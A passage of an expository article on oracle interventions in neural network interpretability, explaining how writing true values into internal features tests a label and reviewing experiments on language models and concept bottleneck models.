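# Oracle interventions on internal features as a test of an interpretation

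## What does it mean to supply the truth through an internal feature?

An oracle intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher proposes that part of the network's internal state represents some quantity. For each input, the researcher replaces the value of that part with the correct value of the quantity and lets the network finish its computation. If the proposal is right, the network should do its task better, and the researcher can often predict by how much. In computer science, an "oracle" is a source of correct answers that the system under study could not have produced itself.

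The experiment belongs to interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers at an internal layer for a given input are called *activations*. Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to the activations, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they stand for.

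A *feature* is any piece of the activations that researchers treat as one unit. The simplest is a neuron, a single number in the list of activations. But neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, so researchers also work with directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the list, and its value on an input is the weighted sum of the activations. Several directions together make up a subspace. A feature can also be an entry in the large dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few such entries.

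A *label* is the human description of what a feature stands for, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural" or "this person's year of birth". The experiment tests this label. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that predict a concept and also causally affect its expression. A looser sense is more convenient here because the experiment can then test for both properties.

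### Three claims in one label

Suppose a researcher labels a direction in a language model "year of birth". The label implies three things, and the earlier ones can be true without the later ones. First, the direction carries the information, so someone who saw only its value could tell roughly when the person was born. Second, later layers use the information, so changing the value changes the output. Third, they use it *as* a year of birth, so moving the value from the 1920s to the 1980s should move the model's answer from the 1920s to the 1980s, rather than just make the answer vaguer or change the subject.

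The usual tool for finding features is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes it as a function g that takes the activations of a network f at some layer and returns a prediction of the property z. In the linear case the prediction is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and the probe learns w and b. High accuracy on fresh inputs is evidence that the activations carry the information, but it still needs a control because a flexible probe can memorise its training data. Belinkov describes one remedy, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that score from the original.

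The probe's score does not take the network's own task into account. The network only provides the activations, so the score is the same whether or not later layers use the information.

A probe that fits its training data more closely can find a direction that works less well in an intervention. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for year of birth to the activations of Llama-2-7B, using prompts that gave a person's name and broke off after "was born in 19". They then tested each probe's direction with an interchange intervention, which replaces a feature's value on one input with its value on another. If the model uses the direction as a year of birth, its predicted decade should move to that of the second person. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the mean squared error in decades was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty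 on large weights (ridge regression) reduced the error to 7.1, although it fitted the birth years less closely on the training prompts.

A careful researcher might have caught that failure, because the unpenalised probe did worse on held-out prompts. Held-out data would not have exposed the failure in the study's other network, a small transformer trained on symbols from a simple random process. The probes for this network decoded the correct probability of each hidden state of the process. The unpenalised probe did so about ten times better than the penalised one, even on held-out data, yet edits along its directions had almost no effect on the output.

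The explanation is arithmetical. If the researcher describes the activations by their principal directions, along which they vary independently, the weight that the probe gives to each one is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of the activation along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. Where the activations hardly vary, σ² is tiny, and a very small covariance turns into an enormous weight. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues are careful to say that a penalty removes this particular failure and does not guarantee a direction that the network uses.

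Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version in a probe for truthfulness on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder entries and ranked these twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 entries were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared entries flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for entries that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. So the probe picked up some of what the model uses, along with much that hardly affects the answer.

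The wording of a label matters too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Nanda and co-workers on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who labelled the current-player feature "black" and set its values accordingly would supply the truth on black's turns and the opposite on white's.

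A written description of a neuron can fail to predict reliably when the neuron activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Among the neurons that GPT-4 scored as best explained, the descriptions predicted activation with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Interventions produced no evidence that the neurons play the causal role their descriptions imply.

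Philosophers of language models make similar distinctions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises as information, use and misrepresentation. Misrepresentation means that the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong. An oracle intervention requires the feature to be wrong in practice at least some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to correct and no gain can appear, however good the label is.

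### The procedure and the gain

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Choose the feature and the layer at which to edit it. In a language model, choose the token position as well.
2. Obtain the true value of the labelled quantity for every test input, from human annotation or by calculation.
3. Convert that value into an activation value, the one the feature should have had if the network had got the quantity right.
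4. Write it in and leave the rest of the activations alone.
5. Run the remaining layers.
6. Score the outputs, and compare them with the untouched network's outputs on the same inputs.

The truth supplied in step 2 is about the labelled quantity, not the answer to the task. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same direction can support quite different interventions at different layers and positions, so the choices in step 1 need to be reported in full. Emneby and colleagues chose layer 8 by fitting a separate probe at each layer and seeing where the edits worked best. This is reasonable, but a fair measurement of the gain needs inputs that were not used to choose the layer.

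The *gain* is task performance with the intervention minus performance without it:

gain = (1/n) Σᵢ [ s(r(h̃ᵢ), yᵢ) − s(r(hᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here hᵢ is the activation at the chosen layer on input i, h̃ᵢ is the same activation after the edit, r stands for the remaining layers, yᵢ is the correct answer, and s scores an output. If s gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gain is a difference between two accuracies.

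The average matters because single successes are easy to find and hard to interpret. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model that evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42. When the researchers amplified a feature they had labelled "multiplication", the model gave the correct answer, −41. This gives some support to the label, but we cannot tell from one expression how often the same edit would correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one.

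### A worked example

Suppose a network's task is to compute y = c1 XOR c2, which is 1 if the bits c1 and c2 differ and 0 if they are the same. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The network must infer both bits from its input, and it stores its estimates in two internal features, f1 and f2, which a researcher has labelled "c1" and "c2". Feature f1 matches c1 on 80% of inputs and f2 matches c2 on 90%, with independent errors. The later layers compute f1 XOR f2 without mistakes.

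The network is right when both features are right or both are wrong, since flipping both bits leaves the exclusive-or unchanged. Its baseline accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Now the researcher sets f1 to the true c1 on every input.

| f1 before the edit | f2 | Share of inputs | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.72 | right | right |
| right | wrong | 0.08 | wrong | wrong |
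| wrong | right | 0.18 | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | 0.02 | right | wrong |

Accuracy after the edit is 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, which is the accuracy of f2, and the gain is 0.16. If the researcher sets f1 to the wrong value every time, the network is right only where f2 is also wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.10. Setting f1 by coin flip gives 0.50. We would not expect an edit that merely disrupted the computation to give 0.10, so it is useful to test the false value as well as the true one.

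The value 0.90 is the *ceiling*, the performance the network should reach if the label is right and only that feature is corrected. For this task, if f1 is right with probability a and f2 with probability b, correcting f1 raises accuracy by (1 − a)(2b − 1), the error rate of f1 multiplied by a measure of how far f2 beats guessing. Correcting f2 instead raises accuracy by only 0.06, to 0.80. Both features have correct labels and both gains are positive, but the label and the error rates together determine a different gain for each feature.

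The size of a gain therefore matters as much as its sign. Suppose correcting f1 raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.79, less than a third of the expected gain. The edit may not have fully taken effect, the later layers may also use a second copy of c1 elsewhere, or f1 may represent something that only overlaps with c1. If accuracy stayed at 0.74, the most likely explanation would be that f1 carries the information but nothing downstream uses it.

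A score above 0.90 should also worry the researcher. After the edit, every remaining error comes from f2, and the true value of c1 contains no information about c2. If accuracy reaches 0.95, the intervention has repaired or bypassed f2 through some effect other than correcting c1. In a case this clean, sampling luck can't explain the excess, because the researcher can count how often f2 is right on the actual test inputs and use that fraction as the ceiling. The measured accuracy should then match it exactly.

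We rarely know what the later layers of a real network compute, so we have to estimate the ceiling. A natural estimate is the unmodified network's accuracy on inputs where the feature already has its true value. In the example this is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, which matches the true ceiling. However, this estimate assumes that the features' errors are independent. If hard inputs tend to cause errors in both features at once, the inputs where f1 is right will be easier than average, and the estimate will be too high.

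### Writing the value in

In the example, the edit is trivial because f1 is a single number that is either 0 or 1. The edit is nearly as easy in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict their answer from those concepts. In other networks, the researcher has to decide which activation represents the true value. For a single neuron, one sensible choice is to overwrite its activation with its average over inputs where the labelled quantity has the desired value.

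For a direction v of length 1, the current value is v·h. To set it to a target t and leave everything at right angles to v unchanged, the researcher computes

h̃ = h + (t − v·h) v

This differs from the more common technique of steering, which adds a vector αv with the same strength α for every input. Steering therefore changes even inputs whose value was already correct. It can show which way a direction moves the output, but supplying the truth requires a change that depends on the input.

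When the feature comes from a probe, the probe's weights can do the conversion. The smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading by δ is δw/‖w‖², and Emneby and colleagues use the multi-output version of this formula to steer their small transformer. The formula also helps explain their inert probes. The change has length |δ|/‖w‖, so when a probe's weights are enormous, an edit too small to affect anything else shifts its reading by the full correction.

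Another option is to follow the probe's gradient. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, worked with an LSTM, a kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, and with probes that predicted whether a sentence's main verb should be singular or plural. They halted the model just after the subject, measured the error between the probe's prediction and the correct label, and moved the activations one step in the direction that reduces the error:

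h̃ = h − η ∇ₕ L

where L is the error and η the step size, which they set to 0.5 by trial. Then the model read on. For a standard logistic probe that predicts a probability p when the truth is c, the step equals η(c − p)w, so it shrinks as the probe's reading approaches the truth. One such step moves the feature towards its true value without necessarily getting there, and the intervention is an oracle intervention in a slightly loose sense.

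Every method that pushes an activation, rather than overwriting it, needs a strength for the push. A raw number means little because activations differ greatly in size between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that one fixed strength can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, and expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the finished edit in much the same way, as ‖h̃ − h‖/‖h‖.

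Choosing the strength that gives the best score and then reporting that score would make the label look better than it is. The steering study *PRISM* (2026) used a stricter routine that would also work well here. It chose the strength on a separate validation set, excluded any value that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks by more than five percentage points, and preferred the smallest strength that did about as well as the best. If no strength helped, it recorded a strength of zero.

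It also helps to inspect the edited activation before interpreting the gain. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes two faults. An edit is incomplete if the old value remains recoverable from the activations, and unselective if it changes other properties along with the target. An incomplete edit can make a good label look bad, while an unselective edit can raise or lower the gain.

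### Truth in the prompt

A researcher can also supply the truth in words, without an internal edit. Xu, Li and Ma (2026) did so in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* with 72 puzzles of 16 images each. One image was a codebook that gave a nonsense code for every colour and head shape, another showed two characters holding particular objects, and the other 14 were distractors. The model had to find the two characters and give their code names in order.

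The study gave models a correct transcript of the codebook, a correct description of the two characters, both, or neither, and kept the images and the question the same. Without help, three commercial models averaged 42.6% accuracy. The description of the characters raised this by 54.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 46.3 to 63.0). The codebook transcript lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, but made almost no difference when the researchers ignored formatting errors. With both kinds of help, the models solved every puzzle.

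The description contained no codes, so it did not reveal the answer, and the result is good evidence that the models could not reliably extract the two characters' appearances from the images but could do the rest of the task. Some of the gain may come from the form of the help, since, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, plain text right before the question is easy to use. *LUMINA* (2026) uses the phrase "oracle interventions" for similar help given to AI agents, which receive the true state of their environment, or a plan, in their context. "Activation oracles" are different. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use the name for language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

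Neither kind of prompt-level help tests a label, because neither targets a specific internal feature. Suppose the exclusive-or network also received a sentence stating the value of c1, and its later layers used that sentence instead of f1. Accuracy would rise from 0.74 to 0.90 whatever f1 represented, the same increase as with the internal edit.

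## What happened when language models were given correct information internally?

Early experiments supplied language models with facts about grammar, because a template or an annotated corpus gives the true value for every sentence. Later ones supplied facts about the world, such as the person or place that links the two halves of a question. Performance rose in most of them, though some of the gains are weaker evidence for the label than they first appear.

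### Grammatical number in an LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues studied how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units. They tested it on 41 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, plus nine nonsense variants of each, made by replacing the original words with random words of the same grammatical type. The model passed an item if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

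Before editing anything, the researchers used their probes to look for where the number information went wrong. In the memory cell of the second layer, the probes averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the model later chose the right verb and 65% where it chose the wrong one. A gap was already present at the subject, before the model had processed any other noun that might interfere. This suggested that the model often stored the wrong number from the start, so the researchers intervened at the subject.

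They applied their gradient step towards the true number to the memory cell and hidden activation of both layers. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. These are net gains of 3 sentences out of 41 and 18 out of 369, so the smaller percentage gain is better supported.

In one test sentence, for example, the unedited model slightly preferred the incorrect "suggest" (log-probability −5.70) to the correct "suggests" (−5.75) after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The edit lowered "suggest" to −6.44 and hardly changed "suggests", which went to −5.69. The scores of the words in between changed by less than 0.03.

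Giulianelli and colleagues cite three further observations. First, the probes were still more accurate several words after the subject, and for some components the improvement grew. Only the improvement at the subject itself was guaranteed, because the edit moved the activations there toward values that the probes would classify correctly. Second, the improvement spread to the LSTM's gates, which the researchers had not edited. The gates control what the memory keeps, takes in and passes on. An LSTM recomputes them at every word from its hidden activation and the new input, so the correction must have entered the model's ordinary computation. Third, on a small corpus, the edit made no strong difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so it is unlikely to have damaged the model in general.

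They concluded that probes can "pick up features that are actually used by the LSTM". The agreement scores support this more directly than the edit's persistence does, because a memory cell carries values forward whether or not anything later depends on them. The paper reports no run with the false number or with an equally large step in a random direction. The correct verb has the same number as the subject, so editing toward the subject's true number came close to supplying the answer.

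### Clause boundaries in BERT

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, a fact one step further from the answer. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". The researchers supplied information about whether the gap was inside or outside the clause, but not about whether the verb should be singular or plural.

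They trained a series of linear classifiers to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions at right angles to one another. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, to keep information about number out of these directions. To mark the gap as outside the clause, they computed

h̃ = h_N − α Σ_w |w·h| w

where h_N is the part of the activation that lies outside the eight directions, each w is one direction of length 1 whose positive side means "inside", and α is 4. The edit gives all eight components the "outside" sign and makes them four times larger. Reversing the minus sign marks the gap as inside.

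In the 12-layer BERT-base, the false value raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. The true value lowered it by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars. The asymmetry is unsurprising because the unedited model gave the wrong verb a probability of only 8% and had usually placed the gap correctly. In sentences the model had originally got wrong, the true value reduced the error by up to 16 points.

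That last figure needs care because an edit that merely pushed the two verb forms towards equal probability would also reduce the error on sentences chosen because the model got them wrong. The controls are more persuasive. Edits in random subspaces of the same size produced very small changes that fitted none of the researchers' predictions. The clause edit also made no significant difference where the boundary should not matter, such as when both nouns were plural. Probes could find the clause information in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect.

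### Redundant copies and dropout probes

An edit can fail even though the network uses the labelled quantity. Suppose the exclusive-or network has a second copy of f1 that its later layers do not use. A probe trained to predict c1 can use either copy, since both are equally informative. If it uses the second copy, an edit based on the probe corrects only that copy, and accuracy stays at 0.74. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use c1. Setting both copies to the true value would raise accuracy to 0.90.

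Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, suspected that this had happened in BERT. Researchers had previously edited BERT's activations towards different parse trees, which are diagrams of how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The edits changed the predictions of the original BERT but not those of a version trained to answer questions.

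They first checked whether such copies exist. For each word, they split the 768 activations at the fourth layer into two halves and estimated the mutual information between each half and the word's depth in the parse tree, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the question-answering model, the halves held 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms), and the whole held 2.8. If the halves had carried separate information, the whole would have held about 5.5. The original BERT gave 2.2 and 2.6 for the halves and 2.7 for the whole, and a version trained on inference gave 2.3, 2.7 and 2.8 in the same order.

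These estimates show a great deal of overlap, but they can't show that the probe and the model use different copies. To address that possibility, Tucker and colleagues trained the probe with dropout, setting a random share of its inputs to zero in each training batch. Relying on one copy would make the probe fail whenever that copy was missing, so the probe had to learn to use all of them. The researchers then switched dropout off and edited the activations by following the probe's gradient, which now reached every copy.

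Training the probes with dropout considerably increased the effects of the edits. In one test of the question-answering model, editing the second layer towards different parses shifted the predictions by at most 2% with ordinary probes and by roughly 20% with probes trained at a dropout rate of 0.5. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting parse trees, so better prediction can't explain the difference. But a probe that draws on more of the activations also changes more of them, so some of the larger effect may come from a larger edit.

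With evidence that the model used syntax, Tucker and colleagues tried to improve its answers by supplying correct parse trees. They wrote 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The answer is the cabinet, but changing "was" to "were" in the first sentence makes it the keys. They knew the correct tree for each sentence from its template. A probe predicted the distance between every pair of words in the tree, and they adjusted the activations at layer 4 until the predicted distances were close enough to the true ones. They had chosen layer 4 using a separate set of prompts with different words.

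The injection raised the model's F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. Dropout probes usually produced larger gains than ordinary probes. The paper plots the test scores without printing a baseline, but it prints scores for the validation prompts. On those prompts, edits at layer 4 reached at most an F1 of 73.4 and 62.5% exact matches with an ordinary probe, and at most 75.8 and 65.6% with dropout probes. Dropout therefore added two or three points on a small set of prompts, a modest benefit compared with the tenfold increase in the earlier test.

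More editing sometimes lowered performance. With a dropout rate of 0.3, the validation F1 was 75.8 when the researchers stopped editing at a loose match to the true tree and 67.2 when they continued to a close one. They saw a similar decline in the main test and suspected that the edits had produced unnatural activations.

### Two models that did not improve

Tucker and colleagues also supplied correct parses to two BERT models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the models on 486 items, such as whether "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". The first model, trained on a general inference dataset, always answered yes and scored 50%. The second had also been trained on examples designed to expose this shortcut, and it scored 99%. Injecting the correct parse of the first sentence did not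 significantly change either score.

The model at 99% could have gained at most one point, so its flat score is almost no evidence about whether it uses syntax. The model at 50% could have improved a lot but did not, which is much better evidence that the injected information did not influence its answers.

For the stronger model, a test that counts movement in either direction is more useful. Tucker and colleagues ran such a test on ambiguous sentences, editing the activations of both models towards each possible parse. No edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%, over a wide range of dropout rates and stopping points. They suggest that neither model may use syntax for these decisions. Their caution is warranted, because a representation that the dropout probes also missed would produce the same result.

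### The missing step in a two-step question

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) studied factual knowledge rather than grammar in *Memory Injections*. To complete "The God of Thunder is the son of", a model has to identify the God of Thunder as Thor and then recall that Thor is the son of Odin. The researchers proposed that models often fail because they don't retrieve the intermediate entity, here Thor, even when they could answer a question that named it. So they added a representation of that entity to the model's activations while it processed the prompt.

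They did this at the attention layers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and the outputs of all the heads in a layer are added together. The intervention adds one more term:

ã = Σⱼ oⱼ + τ B W_Uᵀ

Here oⱼ is the output of head j. B is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the tokens in the entity's name and 0 for the rest. W_U is the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn activations into scores for tokens, so its transpose, W_Uᵀ, turns B into a vector the size of the model's activations. The strength τ ranged from 1 to 15.

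The researchers tested GPT2-Small, which has 12 layers, and GPT2-Large, which has 36. They wrote 106 pairs of prompts by hand and generated another 1,000 from a database of facts. In each pair, one prompt described the intermediate entity and the other named it. Adding "Thor" at layer 9 of GPT2-Small raised the probability of "Odin" from 0.84% to 3.37%. Adding "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" as the location of the world's highest peak from 3.40% to 22.58%.

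Sakarvadia and colleagues tried every combination of layer and strength and reported the best for each model and set of prompts. As a control, they injected common words unrelated to the question at the same layer and strength. The table gives the average percentage change in the probability of the correct answer. The last column, calculated roughly from the average probabilities in the paper, shows how much higher the probability was when the prompt itself named the entity.

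| Model and prompts | Layer, strength | Correct entity injected | Unrelated nouns injected | Entity named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small, hand-written | 7, 3 | +45% | −6.5% | about +80% |
| GPT2-Large, hand-written | 14, 10 | +68% | −9.8% | about +78% |
| GPT2-Small, generated | 6, 5 | +424% | −1.1% | about −19% |
| GPT2-Large, generated | 8, 9 | +204% | +11.8% | about +15% |

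The control shows that the content of the injection matters. The comparison slightly favors the correct entity, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for it on the same prompts. But they also tried unrelated words at every other layer and strength, and on average these never did as well as the correct entity.

The last column is an estimate of the ceiling. If a model fails only because it doesn't retrieve Thor, injecting Thor should help about as much as writing "Thor" in the prompt. The gains on the hand-written prompts fit this explanation, since they are sizeable and stay below the ceiling.

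On the generated prompts, however, naming the entity didn't raise the average probability of the answer in GPT2-Small at all, while injecting it produced the headline gain of 424%. The comparison is imperfect because the injection figures average the percentage changes of individual prompts, leaving out extreme values. The correct answers also had an average starting probability of only 0.00086, so a tiny absolute increase is a huge percentage. Even so, a gain this far above the effect of naming the entity suggests that the injection did more than fill in a missing step. It may, for instance, have directly favoured words related to the entity's name.

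Sakarvadia and colleagues concluded that language models do worse on two-step prompts because certain attention layers fail to recall the intermediate information. The injection is better evidence that this information is missing than that the attention layers are responsible. In GPT-2, the output of each attention layer is added directly to a running total that all later parts of the model use. Adding a vector to the attention output is therefore the same as adding it to the total at that point, so it would help just as much if some other component normally supplied the information.

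The form of the injected value also matters. A later thesis, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024), extended the experiment to seven models, the largest being GPT-J, and compared three ways of turning a name into a vector. The original method gave an average gain of 182% at the best settings. Using the matrix that converts tokens into activations at the model's input gave 228%. Running the name through the model up to the layer of the injection and using the activations there gave 882%. These are still percentage changes in probability, with the problems just described, but the ranking makes sense if later layers respond best to a value in the form that the model produces.

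### Can later layers read the value?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined this question of form more closely, mostly in newer models. They often call the intermediate entity the "bridge" and each step a "hop".

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that attention heads carry the intermediate entity. It identified a small group of heads in Google's Gemma-2-27B that seem to represent a country in two-step prompts. The researchers took these heads' activations from a prompt that linked universities to telephone calling codes and inserted them into one that linked cities to capitals. The model then favoured the capital of the country from the first prompt. Since it gave a capital and not a calling code, the activations had transferred the country rather than a finished answer.

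*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) amplified the output of similar heads in Qwen and Llama models on questions that the models had answered wrongly. Accuracy increased steadily with amplification. This suggests that the correct entity was sometimes present but too weak to determine the answer, although the experiment was not an oracle intervention because the researchers supplied no information from outside the model.

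A model can also be given a correct value in a representation it cannot use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on artificial facts of the form "a is related to b" and "b is related to c". The researchers took the activations the model computed after the first fact, when it was about to produce b, and placed them where b would normally appear as the input to the second. On combinations outside its training, the model failed completely to reach c because it could not use its output representation of b as an input. To fix this, the researchers added training examples that map b to b, so that the two representations come to match.

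*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced the intermediate entity's activation at layer 5 with an activation for the same entity from a different one-step question, then checked whether the model still answered correctly. The results support the view that two-step reasoning generalises as a model's representations of an entity gradually become more alike across contexts. In an oracle intervention, a value taken from one context may therefore not work in another, even when the label is correct in both.

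*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the memory injections. It studied models whose knowledge researchers had changed by fine-tuning or other methods. Such a model could state the new fact when asked directly, but often relied on the old one when answering a two-step question. For example, if the researchers had changed someone's country of citizenship, a model asked for the head of state of that person's country might still answer for the old country.

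To supply the correct entity, the researchers ran the original model on a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan" and recorded its activation for the name. They then used it to replace the activation at the end of the description in the two-step question. Unlike adding a vector built from the model's vocabulary, this method removes the old value and uses a representation that the model itself computes when it reads the name.

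On 213 questions that the changed models had trouble with, the replacement raised Qwen2.5's accuracy to 0.54 or 0.55. Its starting accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on how the researchers had changed the facts. With the replacement, accuracy reached 0.35 to 0.45 in Llama-3 and 0.45 to 0.51 in Qwen3. Writing in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. This contrast between true and false values is stronger evidence than the gain alone. But even in the best case, nearly half the answers were wrong, so either the replacement was imperfect or the second step often fails for other reasons.

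The timing of the value may also matter. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) discusses back-patching, which improves answers to multi-step questions by copying activations from later layers into earlier ones. The paper attributes the improvement to early layers having recalled too little about the entities needed later, with the copied activations supplying the missing information. Like amplification, back-patching adds no correct information from outside the model. But it suggests that a correct value can arrive too late for the layers that need it, which is another reason to report the layer of an edit.

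### Supplying the carry in addition

Arithmetic is a convenient subject because every intermediate value has a definite answer. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on the sum of the digits in its column and on the carry from the columns to its right:

digit = (column sum + carry) mod 10

Wen and colleagues trained probes to predict the carry and the column sum from the model's final layer. When the model's digit was inconsistent with the two predictions, they replaced it with the digit given by the formula. Per-digit accuracy was then 86.7%, about the same as the model's own 86.3%. Using the true carry instead of the predicted one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. They concluded that the carry is the main bottleneck.

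The design resembles the exclusive-or example, in which correcting the less reliable feature produces the larger gain. But the researchers supplied the true carry to their formula and overrode the model's output, rather than writing the carry into an activation and letting the model continue. The result shows that the column sum is readable from the final layer and that most of the errors come from the carry probe. It can't show that the model would use a corrected carry.

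They tested that separately with a steering experiment. For one group of sums, they pushed the final-layer activations along a line from the average position for a carry of 1 to the average position for a carry of 2. The model's preferred digit changed as predicted. It changed under smaller pushes for sums the model had got wrong by one carry than for sums it had got right, as we would expect if the wrong sums lay close to a boundary between carries.

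### Comparing the gain with a natural difference

A gain is easier to interpret beside the change that the full correction would produce. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, build this comparison into the measurement. They take two matched inputs on which a model behaves differently, copy the feature's value from the second into the first, and calculate

fraction reproduced = (behaviour after the copy − behaviour before) / (behaviour on the second input − behaviour before)

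A value of 1 means the feature's value is enough to reproduce the whole difference, and 0 means it has no effect on average.

Che and Li also tested subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small transformer. Earlier researchers had labelled 147 sparse autoencoder entries across six sites in the model as involved in agreement. Che and Li copied the entries' values from singular phrases such as "The nurse" into plural ones such as "The nurses", using nouns that had not been used in the labelling. This reproduced 95% of the natural difference between singular and plural phrases in the model's preference for singular verbs. The effect is much more complete than the LSTM result from 2018, although it measures how far an edit can change the model's preference and not how many errors it corrects.

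The result also depended on how the researchers wrote the values. When they adjusted the activations so that the autoencoder would read back almost exactly the requested values, the fraction fell to 80%. Later layers respond to the activations themselves, so matching the autoencoder's readings more closely to the requested values did not bring the model's behaviour closer to what was intended.

Accuracy did improve in their other test. Ferrando and co-workers had found an autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active for entities the model knows about. The test used 500 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they called an entity by a common name or a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F" for the same video game. Using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the feature's activity.

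If the labelled entry carried the benefit of a familiar name, setting it to its common-name value in a rare-name question should have recovered those 11 points. The measured change was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 1.6). Copying all the activations at the same layer and token recovered 10.6 points, so the information that improved the answers was present there, but the labelled entry was not enough to supply it.

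## What do networks built to accept corrections show?

In the language-model experiments, researchers had to work out where a network kept a quantity and how to write a new value there. Both steps are easy in a *concept bottleneck model*, because its designers assign one feature to each named concept before training, then train the network to put its estimate of that concept there. An oracle intervention is most likely to succeed in such a network, but how much it helps, and sometimes whether it helps or hurts, still depends on how the designers trained it.

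### Encoder and head

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained these models for two tasks. In the first, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, the model identified which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to. Its 112 concepts were visible attributes such as black wings.

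The model has two parts. An encoder e predicts the concepts from the image x, and a head r predicts the answer from those predictions alone:

ĉ = e(x), ŷ = r(ĉ)

The head corresponds to the "remaining layers" in the formula for the gain. To correct concept j, the researcher replaces ĉⱼ with the true value cⱼ and runs the head again. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct path from the image to the answer would undermine the correction, because the path might carry its own estimate of the concept, which the correction would not change.

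Once a researcher has corrected every concept, the head receives the true concepts whatever the encoder outputs, so the same head with an untrained encoder would reach exactly the same score. The gain from a full correction is therefore evidence that the head uses each feature as the concept in its label. Concept accuracy separately measures whether the encoder fills the features correctly. Koh and colleagues' bird encoders got about 3% of the concept values wrong.

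### Three ways to train the head

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In *independent* training, the head learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and the encoder separately learns to predict the concepts. In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

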